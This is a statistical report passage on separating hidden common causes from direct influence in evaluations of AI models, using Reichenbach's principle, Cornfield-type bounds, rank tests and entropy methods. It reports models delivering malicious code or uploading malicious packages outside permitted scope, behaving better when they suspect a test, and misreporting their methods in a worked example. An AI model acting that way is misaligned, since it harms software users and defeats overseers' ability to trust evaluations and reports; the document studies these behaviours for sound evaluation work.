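To judge how uncertain the estimates are, the evaluator should resample whole prompts along with all their answers. Five answers per prompt give more information about each prompt than one does, but a sample of 1,000 prompts is still only 1,000 prompts. Estimating the within-prompt part separately for different kinds of prompt is also useful, because a positive link on some and a negative link on others can average to zero.

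### Across models and within one model

Many evaluations score a capability on one benchmark and a worrying tendency on another. The two benchmarks share no prompts, so researchers can correlate the scores only across models. The factor analyses discussed later in this report mostly use correlations of this kind.

Psychologists have long known that a correlation between people need not hold within any one of them. For example, people who type fast tend to make fewer errors than people who type slowly, because they have had more practice, but when one person speeds up, they make more errors. The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued that the pattern of differences between people matches the pattern of changes within each person only under strict conditions, known as ergodicity. Roughly, the same process must govern everyone, and it must not change over time. AI models fit the first condition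 poorly, since developers train successive models on different data with different methods, often to change the tendencies that an evaluator measures.

Two imaginary models illustrate the consequences. The older one suspects a test in 10% of its runs and takes a harmful action in 54%. The newer one suspects a test in 80% and takes the harmful action in 12%. Suspicion alone could explain the difference. If both models act harmfully in 60% of the runs in which they don't suspect a test, and never when they do, the older model's rate is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% and the newer one's is 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. Alternatively, training may have made the newer model better behaved and, separately, more suspicious, so that each model's rate of harm is the same whether or not it suspects a test.

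The published rates for each model would be identical under both explanations, but the number of harmful actions in the newer model's unsuspecting runs would differ. Out of 300 runs, about 60 would be unsuspecting. Those 60 would contain about 36 harmful actions if suspicion fully explains the difference between the models, but only about 7 if it explains none of it. An evaluator needs the joint frequencies within a single model to tell the explanations apart.

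When researchers pool data from many models, they can give each model its own baseline so that it is compared only with itself. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this in *Propensity Inference*, using more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 test environments. They estimated how 12 features of a situation, such as a threat to replace the model, change the odds that the model acts in ways people would disapprove of. Their regression had a separate intercept for each pairing of model and environment, so a model that misbehaves often in every environment doesn't distort the estimated effect of the threat. The researchers are more confident in their results for individual models than in trends across models.

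### Newer Claude models in the AISI evaluation

After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether other models would also attack an open-source project outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs. Of the Claude models Anthropic released later, Opus 5 did so in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The later models were also far more likely to raise the possibility that the challenge was testing their alignment, meaning whether they would keep to the limits set for them. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs.

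Suspicion and attacks are negatively correlated across these models. Training may have improved the models' conduct, or the models may have learned to recognise when someone is checking. Järviniemi and colleagues do not choose between these explanations, and say they cannot confidently attribute the decline in attacks to better alignment. When they read transcripts from their replication of the original incident, they found that such suspicion generally led models not to attack. This is evidence of a link within runs, but it relies on a reader's judgement, and they did not tabulate the joint frequencies.

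AISI ran each scenario two to five times per model, so in principle its data could support a comparison within models. But in each Claude model, at least one of the two behaviours hardly varies. The analysis of Mythos 5's full reasoning used a single run of each scenario, and 2% of 100 runs is two runs. Mythos 5.1 attacked once in 300 runs, and Opus 5.5 never did. If a behaviour occurs in 0.3% of runs, its covariance with any other behaviour cannot exceed 0.003 in either direction, and with no attacks the covariance is zero.

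The figures still give some reason to doubt that suspicion explains everything. If it did, Opus 5.5 would attack in roughly 60% of the runs where it suspected nothing, about as often as Mythos 5. The chance of five such runs passing without an attack would be about 1% (0.4⁵). Opus 5.5 delivered no attack in 300 runs, so for suspicion to explain everything, it must have suspected a test in nearly all of them, whether or not it wrote the suspicion down, or its few unsuspecting runs must have fallen on scenarios where Mythos 5 seldom attacked either.

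OpenAI's models show the opposite pattern, but with a different kind of awareness. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, in order of release, attacked in 0%, 7% and 32% of runs. The share of runs in which they said the results of their actions were fabricated also rose, from under 10% to 24% and then 89%. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested has a reason to behave well, whereas one that believes its surroundings are fake may conclude that an attack harms nobody. Counting both as "evaluation awareness" would mix two correlations with opposite signs. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that awareness of the simulation may partly explain the rise in attacks across OpenAI's models but leaves the question open. Of the models here, only GPT-6 Astra varies enough in both behaviours for a useful comparison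 between its own runs. Even so, a single label per run would be crude, because the model often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another.

Anthropic has some evidence from repeated runs of its newer models. It simulated a related incident, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. That statement would be strongly correlated with harmful action if the models seldom made it in harmless runs, but uncorrelated if they made it in every run.

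Comparisons across models also have more ordinary weaknesses. AISI's main evaluation covers about 3,100 runs, but a correlation across models would have only eight data points, five of them from one company's closely related models. The test conditions also varied. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for further text before reaching the turn limit in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% attack rate may be too low. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking, which suggests that a low attack rate can reflect limited ability as well as restraint or suspicion.

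Developers still report evaluation awareness mainly as one figure per model. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic reported high awareness in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but gave little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. Correlating that score with good conduct would not provide that estimate. A transcript counts towards the 43% only if awareness of a test appears to have shaped something the model chose to do, so the definition already includes a link with behaviour.

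## What do the joint frequencies of two yes-or-no behaviours reveal about a hidden cause?

After checking for filters, shared graders and overlapping definitions, an evaluator may ask what kind of hidden cause could have produced the table in the invented example. The simplest kind is either present or absent on each prompt and meets Reichenbach's four conditions. Five numbers describe it: the share of prompts on which it is present (c), the model's success rate with and without it (a₁ and a₀), and the misreporting rate with and without it (b₁ and b₀).

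In the table, the model does both things on 20% of prompts, only solves the task on 20%, only misreports on 10% and does neither on 50%. These frequencies must add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* makes the same count for two binary observations and finds that two degrees of freedom remain, so an evaluator could choose two of the five numbers and still match the data.

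The count does not show how much the solutions differ. They might all describe roughly the same cause, in which case the missing information would hardly matter. We have to solve the equations to find out.

### The family of solutions

Write K for the covariance, P(A and B) − P(A)P(B), which is 0.08 in the example. The first section showed that K = c(1 − c)(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀) for a two-state cause that screens off. The overall success rate P(A) is also a weighted average of a₁ and a₀, so

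- a₁ − P(A) = (1 − c)(a₁ − a₀)
- P(A) − a₀ = c(a₁ − a₀)

and the same holds for B. Multiplying the first of these equations by its counterpart for B gives

(a₁ − P(A))(b₁ − P(B)) = (1 − c)²(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀) = K(1 − c)/c

and solving for c gives

c = K / [(a₁ − P(A))(b₁ − P(B)) + K]

The other two unknowns follow in the same way:

- a₀ = P(A) − K / (b₁ − P(B))
- b₀ = P(B) − K / (a₁ − P(A))

*On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause* reaches an equivalent result. The evaluator can choose a₁ and b₁, and the table then determines c, a₀ and b₀. The only limits are that every rate must lie between 0 and 1. This means b₁ must be at least P(B | A), the misreporting rate among successes, because otherwise a₀ would be negative. Likewise, a₁ must be at least P(A | B), the success rate among misreports. In the example, a₁ can be anything from 2/3 to 1 and b₁ anything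 from 1/2 to 1, in any combination.

These lower limits mean that when the hidden cause is present, success must be at least as likely as it is when the model misreports. *The most likely common cause* treats this as a useful property of common causes in general, which predict each effect better than the other effect does.

The table below gives the four corners of the permitted region and one point inside it. Every row reproduces the evaluator's data exactly.

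| Hidden cause | c | a₁ | a₀ | b₁ | b₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger | 0.16 | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Common precondition | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Same as solving the task (A) | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Same as misreporting (B) | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1 | 0 |
| First of the two prompt families | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The rare trigger is present on 160 prompts, and on all of them the model solves the task and misreports its method. On the other 840 prompts, the two behaviours are independent and occur together 40 times by chance. A mechanism that detects a shortcut on a few prompts, and always uses and hides it, would produce these numbers.

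The common precondition is present on 600 prompts. On those, the model solves two-thirds of the tasks and, independently, misreports half the time. On the other 400 it does neither. A model that refused 400 of the tasks outright would fit this description, since a refusal contains neither a solution nor a false account of one. The correlation would then exist only because the evaluator counted refusals along with attempts. The two explanations have very different implications for safety, and the table gives no reason to prefer either.

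In the third row, a₁ = 1 and a₀ = 0, so the "hidden cause" is the same as success: it is present exactly when the model solves the task. The same joint frequencies would result if solving a task directly raised the misreporting rate from 1/6 to 1/2, without any hidden cause. In the fourth row, the cause is the misreport itself, and the same frequencies would result if misreporting directly raised the chance of success. Joint frequencies therefore can't distinguish a common cause from direct influence in either direction.

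Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó noticed that A and B each satisfy Reichenbach's conditions, so they require a "proper" common cause to differ from both events. That requirement excludes very little. If a₁ is 0.99 and b₁ is 0.505, the cause is present on about 40% of prompts and agrees with success on about 99% of them. It counts as proper, but in practice no evaluator could tell it from success. An intermediate step from A to B can also screen them off, as the first section noted. Requiring C to occur before both would exclude such a step, but a table of counts doesn't record when anything happened.

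The table still limits the possible solutions. Because c falls as a₁ or b₁ rises, it is smallest for the rare trigger and largest for the common precondition. In general, c must lie between K / P(neither) and 1 − K / P(A and B), or between 16% and 60% here. Some claims about a two-state cause are therefore testable. For example, the table rules out the first section's illustrative claim that the cause is active on a fifth of prompts and triples the rate of misreporting. When c is 0.2, b₁ must be at least 5/6 and b₀ at most 1/6, so the cause would have to multiply the rate by at least five.

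There is also a lower limit on how often the cause is present when both behaviours occur. Both behaviours occur without the cause on a fraction (1 − c)a₀b₀ of all prompts. All three factors are largest for the rare trigger, so this fraction is at most 0.04. A two-state cause must therefore have been present on at least 160 of the 200 prompts with both behaviours.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare two imperfect tests for a disease without a perfect test to check them against. In this case, c is the prevalence of the disease. *Confidence bounds for the sensitivity lack of a less specific diagnostic test* (2010) shows the possible values as a shaded region instead of a point. In its example, about 82% of results are negative on both tests and 8% are positive on both. The limits above put the prevalence between about 8% and 19%, if both tests are more often positive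 in people who have the disease.

### Why more prompts do not help

More data of the same kind can't separate causes that imply the same joint frequencies, because they all have the same likelihood (the probability of the data under a given explanation). *The most likely common cause* calls this an extreme case, because the likelihood doesn't depend on the unknown quantities once they reproduce the observed frequencies.

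With more prompts, we can estimate the limits of the family more precisely. The standard error of the joint rate is about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 prompts and about 0.13 with 100,000. But if the true frequencies are the ones in the table, c could still be anywhere between about 16% and 60% with the larger sample.

A Bayesian analysis can produce a single best estimate from the same table, but that estimate depends on the priors. For the two-test problem, *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* calls for informative priors on at least two of the five parameters, one for each missing degree of freedom. Doctors may have such information from earlier studies of a test, but an evaluator who suspects an unknown mechanism in a new model usually has nothing comparable. Suppose one evaluator initially thinks a rare trigger is twice as likely as a common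 precondition, and a colleague thinks the reverse. If both explanations reproduce the true frequencies, even a million prompts won't change either evaluator's odds.

A more realistic cause might have several states, such as off, weakly active and strongly active, but this leaves even more undetermined. Mazzola and Evans (2017), in *Do Reichenbachian Common Cause Systems of Arbitrary Finite Size Exist?*, repeat an earlier count by Hofer-Szabó and Rédei that a cause with n states leaves 3n − 4 numbers free, which is two for two states, five for three and eight for four. The evaluator could use a rule such as preferring the simplest solution, which the next section discusses, but the rule would be an assumption about causes that the table does not establish.

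### Common cause completability

The first section mentioned a theorem that one can always extend a probability model to include an event that meets Reichenbach's four conditions. *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause* proves it by splitting every possible outcome into two copies, one labelled C and the other not-C, and dividing the outcome's probability between them. The proportions depend only on which of the two behaviours the outcome includes, so an event can meet the four conditions and still have little to do with causation.

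In the invented example, the evaluator does this by taking the 200 prompts on which the model did both things and tagging 160 of them, chosen at random, with "C". Both behaviours occur on every tagged prompt, so they are trivially independent there because neither varies. The 840 untagged prompts include 240 successes and 140 misreports. If the behaviours were independent among these prompts, 240 × 140 / 840 = 40 would show both, and exactly 40 do. Both behaviours are also more common among the tagged prompts, so the tag satisfies all four conditions, even though the evaluator invented it after the model had finished answering.

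The evaluator could imitate any other solution by changing the proportions. To reproduce the last row of the table of solutions, they would tag 198 of the prompts that showed both behaviours, 162 of those that showed only a success, 77 of those that showed only a misreport and 63 of those that showed neither. These counts match the first prompt family in the previous section, but here the tagged prompts are drawn at random and needn't have anything in common.

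If a second pair of behaviours is also correlated, the evaluator can copy and divide all the outcomes again. The copying leaves every earlier probability unchanged, so the first tag still works. The evaluator can repeat this step to give each correlation in any finite set a common cause, with any values of c, a₁, a₀, b₁ and b₀ that fit that correlation's table. Philosophers call this property common cause completability.

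Each new tag creates new correlations, for instance between the tag and success, but Marczyk and Wroński (2011) proved in *Completion of the Causal Completability Problem* that these can all be explained too. They attach a random number between 0 and 1 to every outcome, which lets events be divided so finely that every correlation has an event of the required kind. They conclude that such explanations are "surprisingly easy" to find, and they see this as a reason to doubt the whole approach as an account of causality.

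The theorem makes the bare principle almost impossible to refute. If no recorded event screens off two correlated events, neither of which causes the other, a defender can always reply that their common cause went unrecorded, and the theorem guarantees that this reply is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore describes the principle as "not falsifiable" when its only requirements are Reichenbach's four conditions. It adds that the theorem doesn't prove the principle true. A successful enlargement counts as evidence for the principle only if the enlarged model belongs to a scientific theory with its own empirical support.

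A testable version has to place more requirements on the cause. Some requirements on the five probabilities can be tested. For example, if a theory held that a two-state mechanism acts on fewer than one prompt in ten, the invented table would refute it, since c can't be below 16%. Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó therefore go slightly too far when they argue that the extra requirements can't concern these probabilities because their construction works for any values that fit the data. But they are right that no such requirement would distinguish a real mechanism from a lottery with the same probabilities.

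Requirements about when and where the cause exists are more useful to an evaluator. Requiring the cause to be a state of the model that exists before it writes its first token rules out the lottery tag. An evaluator can also require the same cause to explain several correlations. The theorem gives each correlation its own cause. Hofer-Szabo, Rédei and Szabo show in *Common-causes are not common common-causes* that some pairs of correlations can't share one. The claim that one two-state mechanism explains several pairs of behaviours could therefore be false. A later section considers what a third behaviour adds.

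### Lower bounds on the strength of a hidden cause

In 1957 the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smoking might not cause lung cancer, and that the two might be correlated because a person's genes influence both. Two years later, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues asked how strong such a common cause would have to be. Ding and VanderWeele (2014), in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*, say the answer settled the dispute. In one large study, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.7 times the rate of non-smokers. To explain that ratio, a genetic cause that is either present or absent would have to be at least 10.7 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least 10.7.

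The same reasoning applies to two behaviours of a model. The product c(1 − c) is largest when c is 1/2, where it equals 1/4. Since K = c(1 − c)(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀),

(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀) ≥ 4K = 0.32

A cause that raised both the success rate and the misreporting rate by 50 percentage points would be too weak, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and the product must be at least 0.32. At least one of the two increases must therefore be 57 points or more. The two prompt families meet the bound exactly, with increases of 64 and 50 points at c = 1/2. A cause with c above or below 1/2 would have to be stronger. The rare trigger, for example, raises the rates by about 71 and 83 points.

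Each increase also has its own minimum, because a weak common cause can't produce a strong correlation. The misreporting rate is 33 points higher among successes than among failures, so the hidden cause must raise misreporting by at least 33 points. Similarly, the success rate is 38 points higher among misreports than among accurate reports, so the cause must raise success by at least 38 points. Ding and VanderWeele trace these conditions to an equation that Cornfield's team derived without seeing its importance. For misreporting, the 33-point gap equals b₁ − b₀ multiplied by the difference between successes and failures in how often the cause is present. Neither factor can exceed 1, so b₁ − b₀ must be at least 0.33.

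These bounds are subject to sampling error, which more prompts do reduce. With 1,000 independent prompts, an approximate 95% interval for K runs from 0.066 to 0.094. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the minimum for the product lies between 0.26 and 0.38.

### Causes with more than two states

With more states, the single product in the formula for K becomes a sum. Mazzola (2017), in *Generalised Reichenbachian Common Cause Systems*, uses a version of the following equation, in which state i occurs on a share cᵢ of prompts and has success and misreporting rates aᵢ and bᵢ:

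K = sum over all pairs of states i and j of cᵢcⱼ(aᵢ − aⱼ)(bᵢ − bⱼ)

A two-state cause has one pair of states, so the sum reduces to the earlier formula. With more pairs, some terms can be positive and others negative. *The Principle of Common Cause* (Forster, 2014) gives an example in which they cancel completely. One fair coin decides whether two lights flash the same colour or different colours, and a second fair coin decides whether the left light is green or red. The coins fully determine both lights, yet their colours are uncorrelated. Of the six pairs of states, one contributes 1/16, another contributes −1/16 and the other four contribute nothing.

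A model could have a mechanism like this that promotes both behaviours on some prompts, and promotes one while suppressing the other on other prompts. So if two behaviours are uncorrelated, the evaluator can't conclude that they have no shared cause. That conclusion would be valid if the cause could have only two states, because K would then be zero only if the cause made no difference to at least one of the behaviours.

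Whether extra states weaken the lower bounds depends on how one measures strength. Ding and VanderWeele compare each state with a reference state, and the bounds are weaker on that measure. For a three-state cause behind the 33-point gap, both differences need only reach 17 points. The bounds do not weaken on a measure that takes in all the states at once.

One such measure is the correlation ratio. To find it for success, take the success rate in each state of the cause, calculate the standard deviation of those rates across prompts, and divide by the standard deviation of success itself. The result runs from 0 to 1, and its square is the share of the variance in success that the cause accounts for. If a cause screens off the two behaviours, K is the covariance between the success rate and the misreporting rate across its states. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard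 deviations. Dividing both sides by the standard deviations of the behaviours themselves gives

(correlation ratio with A) × (correlation ratio with B) ≥ correlation of A and B

In the example, the two behaviours have a covariance of 0.08 and variances of 0.24 and 0.21, so their correlation is 0.08 / √(0.24 × 0.21), or 0.356. If a hidden cause screens off the behaviours, meaning that they are independent once its state is known, then the geometric mean of the shares of variance it explains in each must be at least 0.356. This holds whether the cause has two states, fifty or a continuous range, and for a two-state cause the geometric mean equals the correlation exactly. A cause that explains the same share of variance in both behaviours must therefore explain at least about 36% in each.

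A bound similar to the earlier one of 0.32 holds for any number of states. The standard deviation of a set of rates is at most half the distance between the lowest and the highest, so the range of success rates multiplied by the range of misreporting rates must be at least 4K.

Ratios also work for any hidden cause. In the example, misreporting is three times as common among successes as among failures. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, define two ratios for the cause. One, R, compares how often a state of the cause occurs among successes and among failures, for whichever state makes the ratio largest. The other, S, is the highest misreporting rate in any state divided by the lowest. If the hidden cause explains the whole association, then

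R × S / (R + S − 1) ≥ 3

Both ratios must therefore be at least 3, and they can't both be close to 3. If R is 5, S must be at least 6. If R and S are equal, each must be at least 3 + √6, or about 5.4. No stronger bound is possible, because a confounder that reaches this one always exists.

Cornfield's argument worked because a gene with the required strength was implausible. The same argument is weaker for language models, because a mechanism that is active on half of the prompts and changes two behaviours by 50 or 60 percentage points is plausible when the prompts range from routine arithmetic to open-ended research. The bounds are therefore more useful here for testing candidate causes than for casting doubt on whether a hidden cause exists.

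### Testing a candidate cause against the bounds

Suppose the evaluator finds a yes-or-no signal inside the model that has a correlation of 0.5 with success and 0.4 with misreporting. The product is 0.20, well short of 0.356, so the signal accounts for only about 56% of the covariance. However, the signal may be a noisy reading of a mechanism that does explain all of it. Such noise weakens both correlations, so failing to reach the bound isn't necessarily evidence against the mechanism.

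A candidate that reaches the bound exactly can still fail to screen off A from B. Mazzola and Evans give an example with two equally common states. In one state, A has probability 1/4 and B has probability 1/3, but they occur together 1/24 of the time, half as often as independence would predict. In the other, the probabilities are 1/8 and 1/6, and the joint probability is 1/16, three times what independence would predict. These departures from independence cancel, so the formula for K still gives the correct total of 1/192. An evaluator who can measure the candidate should therefore check for independence within each state.

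The bounds also assume that the hidden cause produces the entire correlation. If solving the task directly multiplies the misreporting rate by 1.5, the hidden cause only has to account for a further factor of 2. By Ding and VanderWeele's formula, the larger of the hidden cause's two ratios could then be as low as 3.4 instead of 5.4.

Mazzola proposes a version of Reichenbach's principle for such cases. It applies when a correlation is larger than we would expect from background knowledge, and the common cause has to explain only the surplus. For example, people with postgraduate degrees normally have higher incomes, so we expect some correlation between the two. A study might find an unusually strong correlation because it sampled a wealthy population, where family money improves both education and job prospects. Within each level of wealth, the correlation should fall to its usual level,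 not to zero.

An evaluator could borrow this idea by running the same prompts on several other models. Suppose the covariance of solving and misreporting is typically 0.05 in those models, because some prompts encourage both behaviours in any model, but is 0.08 in the model under study. If that baseline holds whether or not the suspected mechanism is active, a two-state mechanism peculiar to this model has to account for only the remaining 0.03. The product of its two effects then has to be at least 0.12 instead of 0.32, and a mechanism that raised each rate by 35 percentage points would meet that minimum.

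## Can finer scores or assumptions of simplicity identify the cause from two behaviours alone?

A two-state cause can fit the joint frequencies of two yes-or-no behaviours in many ways, because two of its five parameters remain free. An evaluator might try to narrow the possibilities by grading each behaviour on a finer scale, or by assuming that the cause is simple in some sense. Finer grades can rule out some causes. Assumptions of simplicity can single out one cause, but which one depends on the assumption.

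### The rank test

Suppose the evaluator grades both success and misreporting on three levels, and finds these shares of prompts:

| | No misreport | Minor misreport | Serious misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the task | 0.200 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Partly solves it | 0.067 | 0.200 | 0.067 |
| Fully solves it | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.200 |

The smaller entries are exactly 1/15. Each grade occurs on a third of prompts, so independence would put 0.111 in every cell.

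If a hidden cause screens off the two scores, then within any one of its states, each cell of the table is the probability of the row's grade times the probability of the column's grade. The rows of such a table are all multiples of one another, so the table has rank 1. The rank of a table is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a weighted sum of the other remaining rows. The evaluator's table is a weighted average of these rank-1 tables, one for each state of the cause. Adding k rank-1 tables gives a table of rank at most k, so a cause with k states can only produce a table of rank k or less.

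For a three-by-three table, the determinant is zero exactly when the rank is below 3. Here it is

0.2³ + 2 × (1/15)³ − 3 × 0.2 × (1/15)² ≈ 0.0059

so the rank is 3, and no two-state cause can explain the table. With 1,000 independent prompts, the standard error of this determinant is about 0.0007, so chance is not a plausible reason for the difference from zero.

Two states are too few to produce these rows. If the cause had only two states, every row would be a mixture of the same two distributions, so one row would have to be a mixture of the other two. When the model partly solves a task, 60% of its answers contain a minor misreport, compared with 20% when it fails or fully solves the task. Any mixture of the first and third rows would have 20% in the middle column, so it can't produce the second row. By the same argument, neither the first nor the third row can be a mixture of the other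 two.

A three-state cause does fit if each state occurs on a third of prompts and gives one grade of each score a probability of 0.755 and the other two grades 0.1225 each. A diagonal cell then has probability 1/3 × (0.755² + 2 × 0.1225²) = 0.2, as required. Direct influence fits equally well if the success grade leads to the corresponding misreporting grade 60% of the time and to each of the others 20% of the time.

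When a table has rank 2, some two-state cause always fits, but the table doesn't determine how strong its effects are. Suppose a cause is present on half of prompts. When it is present, the three grades of each score have probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and when it is absent the order is reversed. The cause raises the rates of both serious misreports and full solutions from 10% to 60%. A different cause, also present on half of prompts, would produce the same table if it raised serious misreports from 0% to 70% but full solutions only from 17% to 53%. The table leaves two numbers undetermined, as it did for yes-or-no behaviours.

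### Causes with fewer states than the scores

The rank test can also provide evidence against direct influence. Kocaoglu, Shakkottai and colleagues (2018), in *Entropic Latent Variable Discovery*, consider a hidden cause that affects two scores, one of which also directly affects the other. They draw all the model's probabilities uniformly at random. If the cause has fewer states than either score has grades, they prove that with probability 1 no variable with so few states screens off the scores from each other. Direct influence lets each row of the table vary separately, and rows drawn at random are almost never weighted sums of one another. The table therefore has the highest rank its size allows, whereas the common cause alone would give it a lower rank.

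Kocaoglu, Shakkottai and colleagues, in *Applications of Common Entropy for Causal Inference*, extend the theorem to cases where one score directly influences the other and there is no hidden cause. An evaluator who finds a low-rank table can then infer a hidden common cause with no direct influence, provided there is no selection bias and two other assumptions hold. The first is that any hidden common cause has fewer states than either score. The second is that if one score influences the other only through a hidden intermediate step, that step does not have so few states. If the rank is high, the test indicates direct influence but can't establish whether there is also a hidden cause.

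The theorem doesn't help with yes-or-no behaviours. A cause with only one state never varies, so it can't produce a correlation. The determinant of a two-by-two table is the covariance (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.08 in the invented example), so a non-zero value means only that the behaviours are correlated.

The theorem's "with probability 1" also assumes that the probabilities are drawn at random, and real mechanisms can violate this assumption. *Detecting low-complexity unobserved causes* (Janzing, Sgouritsa and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a threshold. Suppose a rubric scores solutions from 1 to 10, but the model's account of its method depends only on whether the solution scored at least 7. The rows for scores 1 to 6 are then proportional to one another, as are the rows for 7 to 10. The table has rank 2 although there is no hidden common cause, and an evaluator relying on the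 theorem would wrongly infer one.

A two-state intermediate step has the same effect. Janzing and colleagues developed their method for genetics, where they consider a variable with few values more likely to be a common cause than an intermediate step. In a transcript, the intermediate step could be a single line showing whether the tests passed. An evaluator can look for such a line, but has no general reason to think a two-state variable is a common cause.

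From rank 3 upwards, a low rank doesn't even guarantee a cause with that few states. Janzing and colleagues describe four distributions over four grades that a table of rank 3 can contain, although no three distributions can be mixed to produce all of them. In one such table, each row has two cells of 1/8 and two of zero:

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
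| Row 2 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Row 1 plus row 4 equals row 2 plus row 3, so the rank is 3. But building one row from the others requires subtraction, and a cause can't have a negative probability of being in some state, so it must have four states.

### LatentSearch

Counting states gives a state that occurs on one prompt in a million the same weight as one that occurs on half of them. Entropy takes these frequencies into account. If state i has probability cᵢ, the entropy in bits is −Σ cᵢ log₂ cᵢ. A switch that is on for half of prompts has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is on for 1% has 0.08 bits. The common entropy of two scores is the lowest entropy of any variable that screens them off.

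LatentSearch, the algorithm of Kocaoglu and colleagues, looks for a low-entropy cause by repeated adjustment:

1. For each cell of the table, guess at random how likely the cause is to be in each state.
2. From these guesses, calculate the probability of each state overall, within each row and within each column.
3. For each cell, multiply a state's probability in that row by its probability in that column, and divide by its overall probability raised to the power 1 − β. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
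4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

With β = 0, step 3 is Bayes' theorem for a cause that screens off the scores. A positive β gives an advantage to states that are already common, so rare states shrink and the entropy tends to fall. The quantity that the algorithm tries to minimise is

remaining dependence + β × entropy of the cause

where the remaining dependence is the conditional mutual information, which is zero exactly when the cause screens off the scores. In the three-by-three table, a constant "cause" has no entropy but leaves all 0.21 bits of dependence unexplained. The three-state cause described earlier explains all of it, at a cost of 1.58 bits. Running the algorithm with different values of β shows how much dependence a simpler cause would leave. It can settle on a solution that isn't the best, so Kocaoglu and colleagues start it from many random guesses.

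Kocaoglu and colleagues take the lowest-entropy solution that leaves almost no dependence between the scores. If its entropy is below a threshold, they infer a common cause alone, and otherwise they infer direct influence. They suggest a threshold of 0.8 times the entropy of the less variable score, based partly on a collection of real cause-and-effect pairs, most of which had a common entropy above that level. They also tried the method on census records of 45,222 people. With the factor at 0.8, they found the same links between attributes as a standard algorithm, except for one, but with the factor at 1 they found none.

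Entropy can help identify the cause of a correlation between yes-or-no behaviours if the evaluator already knows that any hidden cause has very low entropy. Kocaoglu and colleagues prove that as the upper limit on that entropy approaches zero, the share of randomly drawn models in which one can recognise a common cause acting alone approaches 100%. In the invented example, the simplest two-state cause is the rare trigger, with c = 0.16 and an entropy of 0.63 bits. If the evaluator knew that no hidden cause could exceed 0.5 bits, direct influence would have to explain some of the correlation. For a two-state cause, that limit means being present on less than 11% of prompts or more than 89%. It is hard to see how an evaluator would know this about a mechanism that nobody has found.

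### Grades that occur in only one state

A two-state cause becomes identifiable if one grade of a score occurs only when the cause is present and another only when it is absent. Janzing and colleagues call this property "purity" and prove that it determines everything about the cause except which state to call "present".

Suppose success is yes-or-no and misreporting has three grades. The shares of no, minor and serious misreports are 17.5%, 37.5% and 45% when the model solves the task, and 52.5%, 32.5% and 15% when it fails. Under a two-state cause, the distributions for the two states lie on the straight line through these two points, further out on either side. A step from failure to success changes the shares by −35, +5 and +30 percentage points. Half a step beyond success, the shares are 0%, 40% and 60%, and half a step beyond failure they are 70%, 30% and 0%. Going any further would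 make a share negative. Under purity, the two states lie at these limits, so the cause was present on 75% of successes and 25% of failures.

The data can't confirm that the states lie at the limits. Purity is also too strong an assumption for two yes-or-no behaviours, because it requires misreporting to be certain in one state and impossible in the other. The "hidden cause" would then be identical to misreporting.

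### Additive noise

For continuous scores, Janzing, Peters and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying confounders using additive noise models*, assume that each score is a smooth function of the hidden cause T plus noise:

X = u(T) + noise in X, Y = v(T) + noise in Y

The cause and the two noise terms must be independent of one another. Without noise, all the points on a plot of Y against X would lie on a curve. Noise scatters them around it, and we can separate the two noise terms by how the scatter changes along the curve.

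Among prompts with a given value of Y, the variance of X is approximately

variance of noise in X + s² × variance of noise in Y

where s is the amount by which X changes along the curve for each unit of Y. Suppose this variance is 0.05 where s = 1 and 0.11 where s = 2. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.02 for the noise in Y, which leaves 0.03 for the noise in X. If both noise variances are substantial, Janzing and colleagues infer a common cause. If the noise in X is almost zero, X is practically the same thing as T, and they infer that X causes Y.

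This calculation works only if the curve bends, because on a straight line s never changes, which leaves one equation for two unknowns. When both functions are linear and the cause and the noise have normal distributions, many different hidden causes fit the data. Janzing and colleagues prove that the noise can be recovered, but their proof covers only the limiting case where the noise is small compared with the scale on which the curve bends. They expect the result to hold more widely.

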